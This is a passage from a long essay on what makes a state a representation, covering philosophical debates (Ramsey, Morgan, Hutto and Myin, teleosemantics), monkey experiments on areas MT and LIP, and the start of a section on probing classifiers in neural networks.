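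Morgan also finds a gap in the argument. At most, it shows that a system's use of a detector's covariation with something isn't enough to make the detector a representation. The detector may still be one for some further reason. For example, fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. These neurons keep the fly cool, just as the tree keeps the person on the bench cool, but they may also give the fly information about where the heat is. Similarly, someone who reads a weather report to decide whether to take an umbrella also learns how likely it is to rain.

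Tree rings don't get as far as this dispute, because their number isn't even a relay.

### Why Ramsey accepts maps

Ramsey does think that theories in the older, "classical" tradition of cognitive science, which treats the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols, often posit real internal representations. According to these theories, the brain solves a problem by building a model of something and working on the model. For instance, a system might work out how two people are related by tracing the links in an internal family tree. The symbols in the tree stand in for the people, and the system gets the right answer because the links between the symbols match the links in the family.

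Ramsey uses toy cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend to show that a model needs no reader. One car has a rod that serves as a detector, turning the steering wheel the other way when something pushes it in. Another has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels. For Ramsey, the groove stands in for the road. If the groove had an extra bend, the car would leave the road at that point, and the mismatch between groove and road would explain why.

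The groove is a structural representation, meaning one that works through structural correspondence. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual formal definition of this relation. Let f be a rule that pairs each internal state with something in the world, let V be a relation between internal states, and let H be a relation between things in the world. The two sets correspond if, for any internal states a and b,

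V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b))

On a map, a and b might be two dots, V the relation of being north of something on the page, and H the relation of being north of something on the ground.

Such correspondences are very common. A map of the New York subway might match the connections between some group of neurons in a reader's brain, but it doesn't represent those neurons. Ramsey replies that what we are trying to explain determines what a model represents. If a theory explains how a rat finds its way home, the map in the rat's head is a map of the rat's surroundings. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists began to study rats.

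Morgan prefers three conditions from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. The internal states must correspond in structure to something outside, causal links must establish and maintain that correspondence, and the states must guide how the organism behaves towards that thing. Under these conditions, the map in the subway example does not represent the neurons, because it neither depends on them nor helps anyone deal with them.

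The rings in a trunk meet the first two conditions very well. One ring lies outside another if and only if the tree grew it in a later year, and growth in successive years creates this order. A missing ring doesn't disturb the order, but a false ring does, because two rings then belong to the same year. The widths of the rings also follow the good and bad seasons. If structure were enough for representation, the rings would represent the tree's life in detail. They fail only the third condition, because they don't guide anything the tree does.

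### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin make a broader objection, which applies to maps in the head as well as to detectors. In a post about *Evolving Enactivism*, they return to the Hard Problem of Content, their challenge from *Radicalizing Enactivism* to explain truth and accuracy using only what nature already contains. Attempts to do this usually rely on covariation, structural correspondence and biological function.

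Covariation and structural correspondence are plentiful in nature, but they don't set a standard of correctness by themselves. Teleosemantics tries to supply one by adding natural selection. Hutto and Myin argue that this falls short for two reasons. First, they think we can fully explain how a simple creature deals with its surroundings without mentioning content. Second, selection provides a standard for working well rather than for being true, since a heart that stops has malfunctioned without representing anything falsely.

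Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find a further demand in Hutto and Myin's books, that a state with content must present its object in a particular way. Oedipus's belief, for example, presented Jocasta as a good person to marry and not as his mother. Hutto and Myin argue that selection isn't sensitive to such differences, so a frog's evolutionary history can't determine the description under which its state picks out prey.

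They argue that simple minds have what they call Ur-intentionality, from the German prefix for "original", instead of content. A frog's state is directed at flies because of the frog's evolutionary history, and the frog can succeed or fail in dealing with them. But the frog doesn't represent the flies as being any particular way. Content comes later, with language and other shared practices, when people hold themselves and each other to standards that don't depend on what any one person does.

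The claim that shared practices create content may seem circular. Taking part in a shared practice requires a mind, and minds are directed at things. If being directed at something requires content, then content must exist before the practices that are supposed to create it. Hutto and Myin reply that being directed at something does not require content. On their view, the first people to develop these practices had minds directed at the world, but their mental states did not yet have content.

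On this view, the forester's notebook entry has content because it belongs to a practice of stating and correcting ages. The frog's state has a target but no content. The tree's rings have neither, because selection never shaped their number to deal with anything.

### Whether function can supply truth

In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) agrees that covariation isn't content, but says that the main theories have never claimed it is. In Dretske's theory, content comes from the function of indicating something, which covariation alone doesn't provide. Indicating something already connects a property with a thing, such as being red with the object in view, so there is something that could be true. When a person with damaged vision sees figures that aren't there, the activity in the visual system still has the function of indicating them, so it has false content. Miłkowski accepts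 that Dretske's account has other faults but thinks it solves the problem in principle.

Hutto and Myin would answer that "has the function of indicating a figure" describes a job, and that failing at a job is not the same as being wrong. Mann and Pain have a better reply, based on Millikan's version of teleosemantics. They agree that adding a function to a correlation might not be enough. But Millikan starts from a sender and a receiver that evolved together, not from a correlation, and asks which rule connecting signals with the world would let the receiver do its job.

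The honeybee's dance shows why a rule matters. If each second of waggling corresponds to 200 metres, a three-second dance is supposed to match nectar 600 metres away, even if no bee has ever danced for exactly that long before. If the nectar is actually 400 metres away, the dance has failed, and we can use the rule to work out that it overstated the distance by 200 metres. No comparable rule links a particular heartbeat to a particular state of the world, so a failing heart is not inaccurate about anything.

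Accuracy seems to require nothing more, unless the bees must also be able to treat the dance as true or false. Hutto and Myin seem to require something like this, since they tie content to people who hold themselves to standards. If truth does require this ability, bees have no content, and neither does any creature without a language or something close to one. The disagreement is then partly about how demanding the definition of "true" should be.

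Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to explain how a representation presents its object in a particular way. Philosophers introduced these "modes of presentation" largely to solve puzzles about how someone can believe one thing of Jocasta and the opposite of Oedipus's mother. Millikan solves the puzzles differently, and if her solution works, teleosemantics doesn't have to explain modes of presentation. The reply is only as strong as her solution, but it shows that the demand to explain modes of presentation is separate from the one about truth.

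Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They accept that sentences in a natural language have content, even though nobody has a complete theory of what makes those sentences true. If the lack of a theory is a reason to deny content to simple minds, he argues, it is also a reason to deny it to language. But denying it to language is self-defeating, because someone who says that nothing is ever true or false can't consistently claim that this is true. Hutto and Myin reply that their explanation of language can draw on other sciences, including anthropology and developmental psychology, which may succeed where covariation and selection fail. This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't yet explain how practices that began without content came to have it. Hutto and Myin describe their account as a sketch.

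None of the replies would show that tree rings have content. Mann and Pain chose rings and smoke as examples of carrying information because the correlations exist without any sender or receiver.

### Clocks in plants

Morgan's main objection to Ramsey is that detectors and structural representations are the same thing. The metal strip in a thermostat, one of Ramsey's standard detectors, bends further when the room is hotter. The order of its positions therefore matches the order of the temperatures, so the two correspond in structure by the definition above. The strip could not measure temperature without this correspondence. Even a detector with only two states has a structure, though a very simple one. Morgan says that an oil light on a dashboard distinguishes fewer conditions than a fuel gauge but is no less a measuring instrument.

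His best example is the circadian clock, a chemical cycle inside cells that lasts roughly 24 hours and that daylight keeps in step with the Earth's rotation. The stages of the cycle correspond to times of day, and the organism relies on this correspondence to do things at the right hour. The clock therefore meets both Gallistel's conditions for a structural representation and Dretske's conditions for an indicator with a job, and both philosophers regard such clocks as representations. The Somalian cavefish, by contrast, has a clock that fails both sets of conditions. Its ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years, and its clock now has a period of 47 hours. The clock still helps to regulate the fish's metabolism, but it doesn't keep time with anything outside the fish.

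Plants have these clocks too. A mallow called *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves during the night to face the point where the sun will rise, and it can continue doing this for several days without sunlight. Thale cress, the weed whose *FLC* gene responds to winter, uses its clock to prepare chemical defences against insects before they start feeding, even in the dark.

These cases matter because many philosophers think the mark of a real representation is that a system can use it "offline", when the thing it represents is absent. The mallow seems to use a representation this way. Morgan concludes that structural representation, even with offline use added, doesn't explain what is special about remembering or planning a holiday. He doesn't conclude that plants have minds. According to Morgan, Ramsey has agreed that the clocks in plants might count as structural representations, since on Ramsey's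 view a representation need not be mental.

Almost all organisms have a circadian clock, so an oak very probably contains something that represents time by these standards. It would be in the daily chemistry of the cells, which helps the tree do things at the right time of day. The tree doesn't use its rings to time its activities, although they are a far more impressive record of time.

### Whether maps differ in kind from detectors

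If detectors and maps are the same kind of thing, Ramsey can't hold that maps are representations but detectors aren't. Morgan's argument makes both look like representations of a modest sort. Facchin concludes that neither is a representation.

He begins with what he considers the most demanding account of structural representation, by Paweł Gładziejewski. It requires that a state resemble its target in structure, guide the system's actions through this resemblance, be able to operate without contact with the target, and have errors that the system can detect. A road map meets all four conditions. Its layout matches the roads, a driver follows it, a tourist can study it at home, and travellers who keep getting lost will realise that it is wrong.

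Facchin then designs a smoke alarm that meets them as well. In an ordinary optical alarm, smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensor, which closes a switch and sounds the alarm. Suppose fires in a certain building also produce heavy, toxic fumes that stay near the floor after the fire is out. The alarm is on the ceiling and can't detect them. An engineer adds a capacitor, a component that stores charge while the switch is closed and releases it slowly afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and also leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the fumes remain.

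The charge rises and falls as the fumes do, and the alarm works properly only because of this match. The capacitor never comes into contact with the fumes. To meet the last condition, the engineer adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms a fire. Facchin thinks the capacitor is still nothing more than a battery that keeps an alarm ringing. If it meets all four conditions without representing anything, the conditions can't be what makes a map in the brain a representation.

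The weak point is the claim that a capacitor represents nothing. Someone who agrees with Morgan could accept everything else and say that this capacitor does represent the amount of fumes. Suppose the ventilation breaks down and the alarm stops while the fumes are still there. Calling the capacitor a flat battery doesn't explain the failure, since it would have been just as flat at that moment on a day when the alarm worked perfectly. The alarm failed because the charge no longer matched the amount of fumes. However, an engineer chose the capacitor for this purpose, so any estimate it contains may be the engineer's.

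Artiga thinks the two sides often talk past each other because they mean different things by "using" a structure. He describes a cricket with a cell that fires rapidly when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. If a drug raised this to 100 times, but the cell still went on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often. The cricket uses each state of the cell, but not the relation between the states. A traveller using a map to get from Paris to Berlin does use the distances between the dots, so moving the dots would mislead the traveller even if each were still labelled correctly.

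This gives structural representation a stricter meaning, which excludes the cricket's cell. Artiga shows how one can make it stricter still, and finds something in nature that plausibly meets each version:

| What the definition requires | What meets it |
|---|---|
| A structural correspondence explains why using the individual states succeeds | The cricket's on-off cell |
| The system also relies on relations between the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
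| In addition, some component responds to those relations | Cells that respond when other neurons fire in step, which may show that two features belong to one object |
| In addition, the system performs various mathematical operations on the states | An insect that compares a stored view with what it sees now |
| In addition, the system can do this offline | A rat whose brain runs through a route before the rat takes it |

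The first two definitions are too weak to separate maps from detectors, since a learned association may be no more than two connected detectors. The last three exclude simple detectors, but Artiga suspects that the conditions they add, rather than structure, are what exclude them. A rat that can consider a route before taking it is a convincing case of representation because it can deal with something absent. This may require structure, but the cricket's cell has structure too, so structure alone can't make the rat's case convincing. The added conditions also don't reliably occur together, so it is doubtful that they define a single natural kind.

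Ramsey's toy car is hard to place in the table. Rearranging the bends in the groove would send the car off the road, so the relations between the parts matter. But the rudder touches only one piece of the groove at a time, so no component responds to the relations between pieces, and the car can't use the groove before it sets off. The example Ramsey used to explain structural representation may not count as one under the stricter definitions. This supports Artiga's view that there is a series of differences and no single boundary. Tree rings, however, don't meet even the weakest definition, because it requires the system to use the states.

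### States that leave the behaviour open

Ward applies Ramsey's challenge to states that direct what a system does, such as intentions and motor commands, and takes no side in the dispute about detectors. For states that direct behaviour, the counterpart of a detector is a trigger, which reliably causes one particular behaviour. When a nerve cell in the spine fires, a muscle contracts, but we gain nothing by saying that the cell represents the command to contract.

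She answers that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A state in the part of a monkey's brain that plans movement can lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object. In each case the monkey ends up holding the object, so mentioning this outcome explains something that a list of muscle movements would miss. The state doesn't have to actually produce different behaviours, as long as it would if, say, the monkey injured a finger. Ward adds that the state must make a specific contribution to the outcome. For example, activity that merely keeps the body balanced contributes to throwing a ball without representing the throw.

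The difficulty is deciding what counts as a different behaviour. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are two behaviours, then the heart has two ways of moving the blood and becomes a representation after all. Ward suggests deciding this by the purposes of the explanation, or counting two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that receives the state treats them differently. She admits that the first option makes representation depend on what we want to explain, and that the second may raise the same difficulty elsewhere.

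Thale cress, a marginal case for Shea, is fairly clear under Ward's proposal. The silenced *FLC* gene helps bring about flowering by only one route, so as a directive state it is a trigger. It might still represent the end of winter in a descriptive sense, a possibility Ward's test doesn't address. The number of rings in a trunk directs no behaviour, so it isn't even a trigger.

### Content as a gloss, and representation as something for organisms

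Two milder positions keep the scientists' talk of representation but take it less literally than Dretske or Millikan do. Frances Egan, who complained that theories of content never pick out anything as precise as a thought, holds that content is a gloss. In her view, a computational theory of vision is strictly a description of the mathematical function a mechanism computes, such as one that takes an array of light intensities and gives the places where they change sharply. Saying that the mechanism represents edges connects this mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain, which is seeing objects. In a different environment, the same mechanism might need a different gloss, or none.

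On this view, the long argument about the frog has no single right answer. "Food" suits one kind of explanation and "small dark thing" suits another, and a scientist can choose either without making a mistake. The drawback is that the frog's error in snapping at a pellet is also part of the gloss. Egan's account will not satisfy someone who thinks the frog would be wrong even if no scientist had ever looked at it.

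A gloss still has to help explain something the system can do. Trees have no ability that depends on keeping count of their own age, so saying that the rings represent age to the tree would not explain anything.

The philosopher Mikio Akagi argues instead that scientists are willing to speak of representations only in systems they construe as organisms. This would explain why examples such as the firing pin and the automatic tap seem so decisive. Parts of a gun or a tap may do much the same as a detector in a frog, but nobody thinks of either device as a creature coping with its surroundings. If Akagi is right, we may learn less from Ramsey's examples about what detectors do than about how we regard the things that contain them. But his claim is about how scientists speak, and they could be wrong about which systems have representations.

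Akagi's condition doesn't rule out tree rings, since a tree is an organism. A biologist could regard an oak as coping with drought, insects and day length, and might well find states in it that deserve to be called representations. But the number of its rings wouldn't be part of that account, because the oak doesn't cope with any of these things by keeping track of its age.

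## Present or used: evidence from brains

The philosophers discussed so far disagree about whether a system has to use a state for that state to represent anything, what kind of use counts, and what sets the goals by which that use succeeds or fails. The permissive concept of representation doesn't require use. Dretske, Millikan and Shea all require it, but Ramsey replies that a system can use a state as a mere relay, and Hutto and Myin deny that even a frog's useful signals have content. Millikan says natural selection sets the goals, Dretske says mainly learning does, and Shea includes both, along with survival and design. Neuroscience can help most with the question of whether a brain uses a state, because experimenters can change the activity of neurons as well as record it.

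### Reading a brain from outside

Neuroscientists often try to find out what a brain area represents by decoding, which means working out from recorded activity what a person or animal is seeing or about to choose. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the method with a simple experiment. People lie in a scanner and look at stripes that tilt one way or the other. The scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, so each viewing produces one number per voxel. A program called a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts one tilt if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. The researchers set the weights using part of the data and test them on the rest. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, the activity carries information about the tilt.

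Many researchers then conclude that the area represents the tilt. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum and reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read those patterns. A neuron that receives many inputs roughly adds them up with different weights, so a linear classifier is a plausible stand-in for a neuron reading the pattern. The brain should therefore be able to extract any information that the classifier can.

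Ritchie and colleagues reject this last step because a linear classifier can use any detectable difference, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, most cells in the human area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet one team decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Later work found a bias in V1's overall response to different directions that was absent in V5/MT+. The classifier may have relied on this bias, which has little to do with how either area encodes motion.

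A failure to decode information is also inconclusive. Some areas of the macaque brain contain single neurons that distinguish one face from another, but researchers who applied a classifier to scans of those areas could not tell which face the animal was seeing. Even successful decoding does not show which code the brain uses. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded numbers stored in binary by using features of their decimal form. The method worked because the two systems correspond, although the simulated brain contained no decimal digits.

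De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue that most such studies treat the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when the important question is what the rest of the cortex can receive. They imagine a thermostat in which each pulse of current turns the heater on if it is off, and off if it is on. An engineer who measured only the pulses could not tell whether any given pulse would turn the heater on or off. Similarly, a cell may fire faster whenever an edge appears, but if later areas respond only to the timing of its spikes, the brain does not use its firing rate, just as a tree does not use the number of its rings.

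### Patterns that go with correct answers

Researchers can get better evidence of what information the brain uses by comparing what they decode with how well people perform. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people while they judged the category of a shape. The team could decode the category from the retinotopic cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, whether or not people answered correctly. They could decode it from the lateral occipital cortex, which lies further along the visual pathway, only when people answered correctly. This suggests that only the lateral occipital pattern was guiding the answers.

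A link between blurred lateral occipital patterns and mistakes doesn't prove that the brain uses those patterns, since a lapse of attention could cause both. Ritchie and colleagues add that a region may contain information that is merely correlated with what the brain uses, or that is in a format later areas can't use. They recommend checking whether the detailed structure of the activity predicts behaviour. For example, if the brain sorts objects in roughly the way a classifier does, people should respond fastest to objects whose patterns lie far from the boundary between two categories, and two studies found that they do. This match is harder to dismiss as an accident of the method, but it is still a correlation. A more direct test is to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes.

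### Stimulating and damaging area MT

Salzman, Britten and Newsome ran such a test in 1990 in area MT of monkeys' brains, where more than 90% of neurons respond best to motion in a particular direction. Neighbouring cells respond best to similar directions, so an electrode can activate a group of cells with similar tuning. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe this experiment and two related ones in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*.

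In all three, a monkey watched dots on a screen. Each dot soon vanished and another replaced it. A certain percentage of the replacements appeared a fixed step away in one direction, which looks like drifting motion, and the rest appeared in random places. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right.

In one experiment, researchers recorded from 60 neurons. They compared each neuron's response with that of an imaginary partner preferring the opposite direction, and guessed that the dots were moving in the direction preferred by whichever fired more. For one neuron, this rule was right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% to do as well. For three-quarters of the neurons, the two figures were within a factor of two of each other. An experimenter who watched a single cell could therefore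 often do the task about as well as the monkey, but this shows only that the direction could be decoded from the cell, not that the monkey used the cell's response.

In the stimulation experiment, a weak current activated a cluster of MT neurons on a random half of the trials while the dots were visible. The team tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30 of them, compared with about three expected by chance. At 29 of the 30, the current made the monkey more likely to report motion in the direction the neurons preferred. The current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move that way at one site, and another 20.1% at a different site.

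This effect is hard to attribute to a general disturbance. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating each one pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The current had little or no effect when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. The positions of the lights also varied between experiments, so a given preferred direction did not always go with the same eye movement. This suggests that the current altered a signal about motion rather than a command to move the eyes.

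Damage to MT also affected judgements of direction. After Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin into a small part of it, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots to move together before it could tell which way they were going. The monkey performed as well as before when the dots were on the other side of its visual field, and when it judged the orientation of stationary stripes. MT probably does more than give another area a general boost that it needs to work. The damage alone could not show this, but the stimulation experiment favoured one direction, which a general boost would not do.

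### An area that tracks the decision

Another area, LIP, seemed to contain the decision itself. While a monkey watches the dots, many LIP neurons gradually fire faster or slower, and the change is steeper when the motion is stronger, as one would expect of a running total of the evidence. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) measured how well neurons in each area predicted the choices monkeys made when the dots were the same. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Judging by decoding alone, one would have expected the monkeys to rely more heavily on LIP.

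Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that it had worked. In six sessions with part of MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by an average of 68.5%. In 21 sessions with part of LIP silenced, it fell by an average of 3.7%, which is not significantly different from zero, and the monkeys showed no new preference for either target. Silencing LIP did affect another task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

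LIP therefore seemed to influence where a monkey looks when nothing else determines its choice, but not how it judges motion. Katz and colleagues suggested that LIP's decision-related activity might be feedback from elsewhere or a by-product of long training. If so, the running total in LIP would, like the rings in a trunk, accurately record a process without contributing to it.

### Silent neurons and recovering monkeys

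LIP may still normally contribute to these judgments, with other areas taking over when it is silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this but found no recovery within or across sessions. They also put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP covers, to limit any help from the other hemisphere, and silencing again had no clear effect.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find an effect of silencing LIP, which they reported in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They mapped LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys and silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes had come first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before.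 In the sessions with a clear effect, they were at first right only about 60% of the time when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was correct.

The bias then faded and was almost gone by the 500th trial, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Some other part of the brain must have compensated, so a team that silenced less tissue might easily find no bias. The compensation seems to have been specific to the task, because two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side when tested at the end of a session.

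Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a null result does not rule out a causal role for the silenced tissue. The older experiments on MT support this conclusion. With daily practice, monkeys with small MT lesions recovered completely within a week, so a team that first tested them after they had recovered might have decided that MT did not matter.

A brain may not even need to adjust when it loses a signal it was using. Suppose two areas contain identical copies of a signal that is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion, and a third area adds the copies and chooses a direction by the sign of the total. If one copy disappears, the total halves but keeps its sign, so every choice stays the same even though the third area had been using both copies.

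The LIP result shows less clearly what LIP activity contributes. Silencing LIP reliably made the monkeys favour one side, but it had no consistent effect on their sensitivity to the evidence. A monkey that neglected one side of the screen might behave the same way. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere has evidence for both options, so silencing LIP in only one hemisphere should produce a bias. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't show whether the monkeys were using LIP's running total of the evidence or something else in LIP, such as a signal about which target deserves attention.

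Positive results also need care, because silencing or stimulating one area can disturb others connected to it. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the targeted neurons were responsible. Katz and colleagues raise this problem for an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP had biased monkeys towards one choice. Imaging studies have found such remote effects. According to *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, when monkeys with a silenced LIP still chose a target on the affected side, several areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual, possibly because they were compensating.

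Experiments on other animals have not settled the role of the parietal cortex, the region that includes LIP. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) silenced a frontal and a parietal area in rats, both of which track accumulating evidence from sounds. Silencing the frontal area had a substantial effect, but Katz and colleagues cite the parietal result as a null finding like their own. But in mice, *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing any of several areas, including the parietal cortex, impaired the use of evidence, over periods that differed by area.

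Some recent studies look for a specific pattern of effects instead of asking only whether behaviour changes. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that monkeys took longer to decide when researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus, a structure deep in the brain that helps control eye movements. The delay was longer when the motion they were judging was weak, and in the hardest trials it was about five times the delay in a simple eye movement. If the silencing had only slowed eye movements, the delay would have been the same in easy and hard trials, so the pattern suggests that the monkeys needed more evidence before they stopped deliberating.

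*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, from 2026, applies a similar idea to recordings. Activity in a visual area may predict a choice because it helps cause the choice or because signals about the choice arrive from elsewhere in the brain. The researchers recorded voltages from MT in two monkeys and from V4, an area that responds to form, in two others, before and after silencing the local neurons. Comparing the two recordings helped them separate causal from non-causal signals. They found that signals in different frequency bands had different sources.

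### What the interventions leave open

The MT experiments come about as close as neuroscience has to showing that a brain uses a state. Monkeys' judgments depend on the activity of these neurons and shift toward the direction the neurons prefer. Ramsey could still call the neurons relays, but the same signal can lead to an eye movement in almost any direction, depending on where the lights are, so it does not have one fixed effect as turning the handle of a tap does.

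Neuroscientists also have ways to narrow down what a state is about. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) lists four criteria. A state is sensitive to a feature if it changes with that feature, and specific to the feature if it still does so when other features stay the same. It is invariant to another feature if changes in that feature alone don't affect it, and functional if it causes behaviour. For example, people are less certain about the tilt of faint stripes, so a state that tracks uncertainty will vary with contrast too. To show that it tracks uncertainty itself, researchers have to hold contrast fixed and check that the state still varies with uncertainty. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) uses the same criteria to sort findings about an area that responds to faces, and argues that no kind of evidence is always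 stronger than another.

In LIP, these criteria have to distinguish between many variables. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* describes LIP activity that varies with where a monkey is attending, how much reward it expects from an eye movement, how much evidence it has seen and which category a stimulus belongs to. Researchers have separated some of these variables by showing, for instance, that LIP neurons still accumulate evidence when the monkey doesn't yet know which eye movement it will have to make. Silencing the neurons can't separate the variables, because it removes everything the neurons carry at once.

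Other candidates for what the state represents coincide throughout the monkey's training. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the decision in their tasks can be described as a judgment about the stimulus or about which target is more likely to lead to a drink. Stich raised the same problem about the rat in the Skinner box. Reversing the rewards would separate the two, but the monkey would then begin to learn a new task, so its later behaviour might not reveal what the state had represented before.

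Even MT raises the problem of the frog and the pellet. Nothing on the screen moves in these experiments, since new dots replace old ones. Whenever the monkey does the task correctly, its MT activity is false if it represents an object moving upwards, but true if it represents a certain pattern of changing light. When the electrode makes a monkey report upward motion among dots that are jumping at random, both contents are false. The stimulation experiment would have had the same result on either reading, so choosing between them requires a theory of content, such as Millikan's or Neander's, as well as data.

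### What scientists mean by the word

Several surveys have asked whether brain researchers have use in mind when they speak of representation. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017), Oscar Vilarroya wrote in 2016 to 266 researchers who had published on decoding or on place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, and 102 answered his questions. Almost all described a relation between something neural and something in the environment. Some said that the activity points to a feature, and others that it carries information about the feature, encodes it or maps it. Vilarroya thinks most would accept that a neural representation is activity that stands for a feature of the environment within the workings of the brain. This definition suggests that the activity has a role in the brain but doesn't specify what the role is.

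In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested how people apply the word "represent" instead of asking them to define it. They gave 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers short descriptions of experiments. In a typical one, a brain area responds when people see faces. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the activity represents the faces, is about them, identifies them, carries information about them, processes them or responds to them.

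The descriptions varied in ways that matter to the philosophical dispute. The activity came from either one neuron or a whole brain area, and the area responded either to faces alone or to both faces and houses. Some participants read only that the activity was correlated with faces, while others also read that the area belonged to a wider network. In another case, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, and participants said whether that response was an error.

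The three professions answered similarly. They were unsure which activity counts as representation, and they preferred causal descriptions such as "responds to". Favela and Machery suggest that scientists should consider reforming the concept or giving it up. In a commentary also titled *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Richmond (2023) finds the experiments revealing but argues that their conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

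The uncertainty may also be to the participants' credit. Activity in LIP predicts choices better than activity in MT, yet silencing LIP may change very little. Someone who knows this has good reason to treat a recording as evidence of what an area responds to, but not of what it represents.

According to The Transmitter (2025), Favela and Machery have since become more tolerant, and argue in a follow-up paper that it may be acceptable for researchers to use the word in slightly different ways. In the essay *What are we talking about?*, a group of researchers who themselves disagree about the definition ask scientists to take account of these different uses, which range from a simple correlation to a model of the world that works offline. Often the looser use does no harm. The full title of the 2026 study of MT and V4 describes signals as "represented in" certain frequency bands, and few readers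 will think that the bands stand for anything. "LIP represents the decision" is riskier, because it can mean either that an experimenter can read the decision from LIP or that the monkey relies on LIP to make it.

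## Present or used: evidence from artificial networks

In an artificial network, unlike in a monkey's brain, experimenters can record every unit, change any of them by an exact amount, and run the same input again with a different change. If it is possible anywhere to separate the information a system uses from the information it merely carries, it should be possible here.

These networks work in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The numbers are the network's activations, and the list at a given layer, written h, is the usual candidate for the vehicle of a representation. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

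### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Yetman gives the example of a translation network whose input may be English or French. To find out whether its first hidden layer carries information about the language, researchers run many labelled sentences through the network and save h for each one. They then train a probe on most of the saved lists. A linear probe works like the linear classifiers that neuroscientists use for decoding, but turns the weighted total into a probability:

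p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and p is the probability the probe gives to "French". The first guesses are random. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure adjusts w and b to reduce the error but leaves the network unchanged. After training, the researchers measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen.

The probe's accuracy sets a minimum on how much information the activations carry. If half the sentences are French and the probe is right 90% of the time, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the language, by the same calculation as for the young and old trees. A probe's failure is weaker evidence, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't extract. Yetman compares probes to children on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult can too, but a child's failure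 doesn't show that an adult would fail. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes, because the later layers of a large network could extract anything that such a probe can.

A successful linear probe shows that information is present and that the network could use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey by Yonatan Belinkov, found that researchers had drawn several different conclusions from high probe accuracy, and that it was not obvious which of these conclusions the accuracy supported.

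### Why high accuracy proves little

In the late 2010s, researchers often used probes to argue that language models encoded parts of speech and other grammatical properties. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that a probe also learns, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. They proposed also giving each probe a control task. As *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains, a control task assigns every word a random label, so "dog" might be type 3 and "run" type 17 in every sentence. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label.

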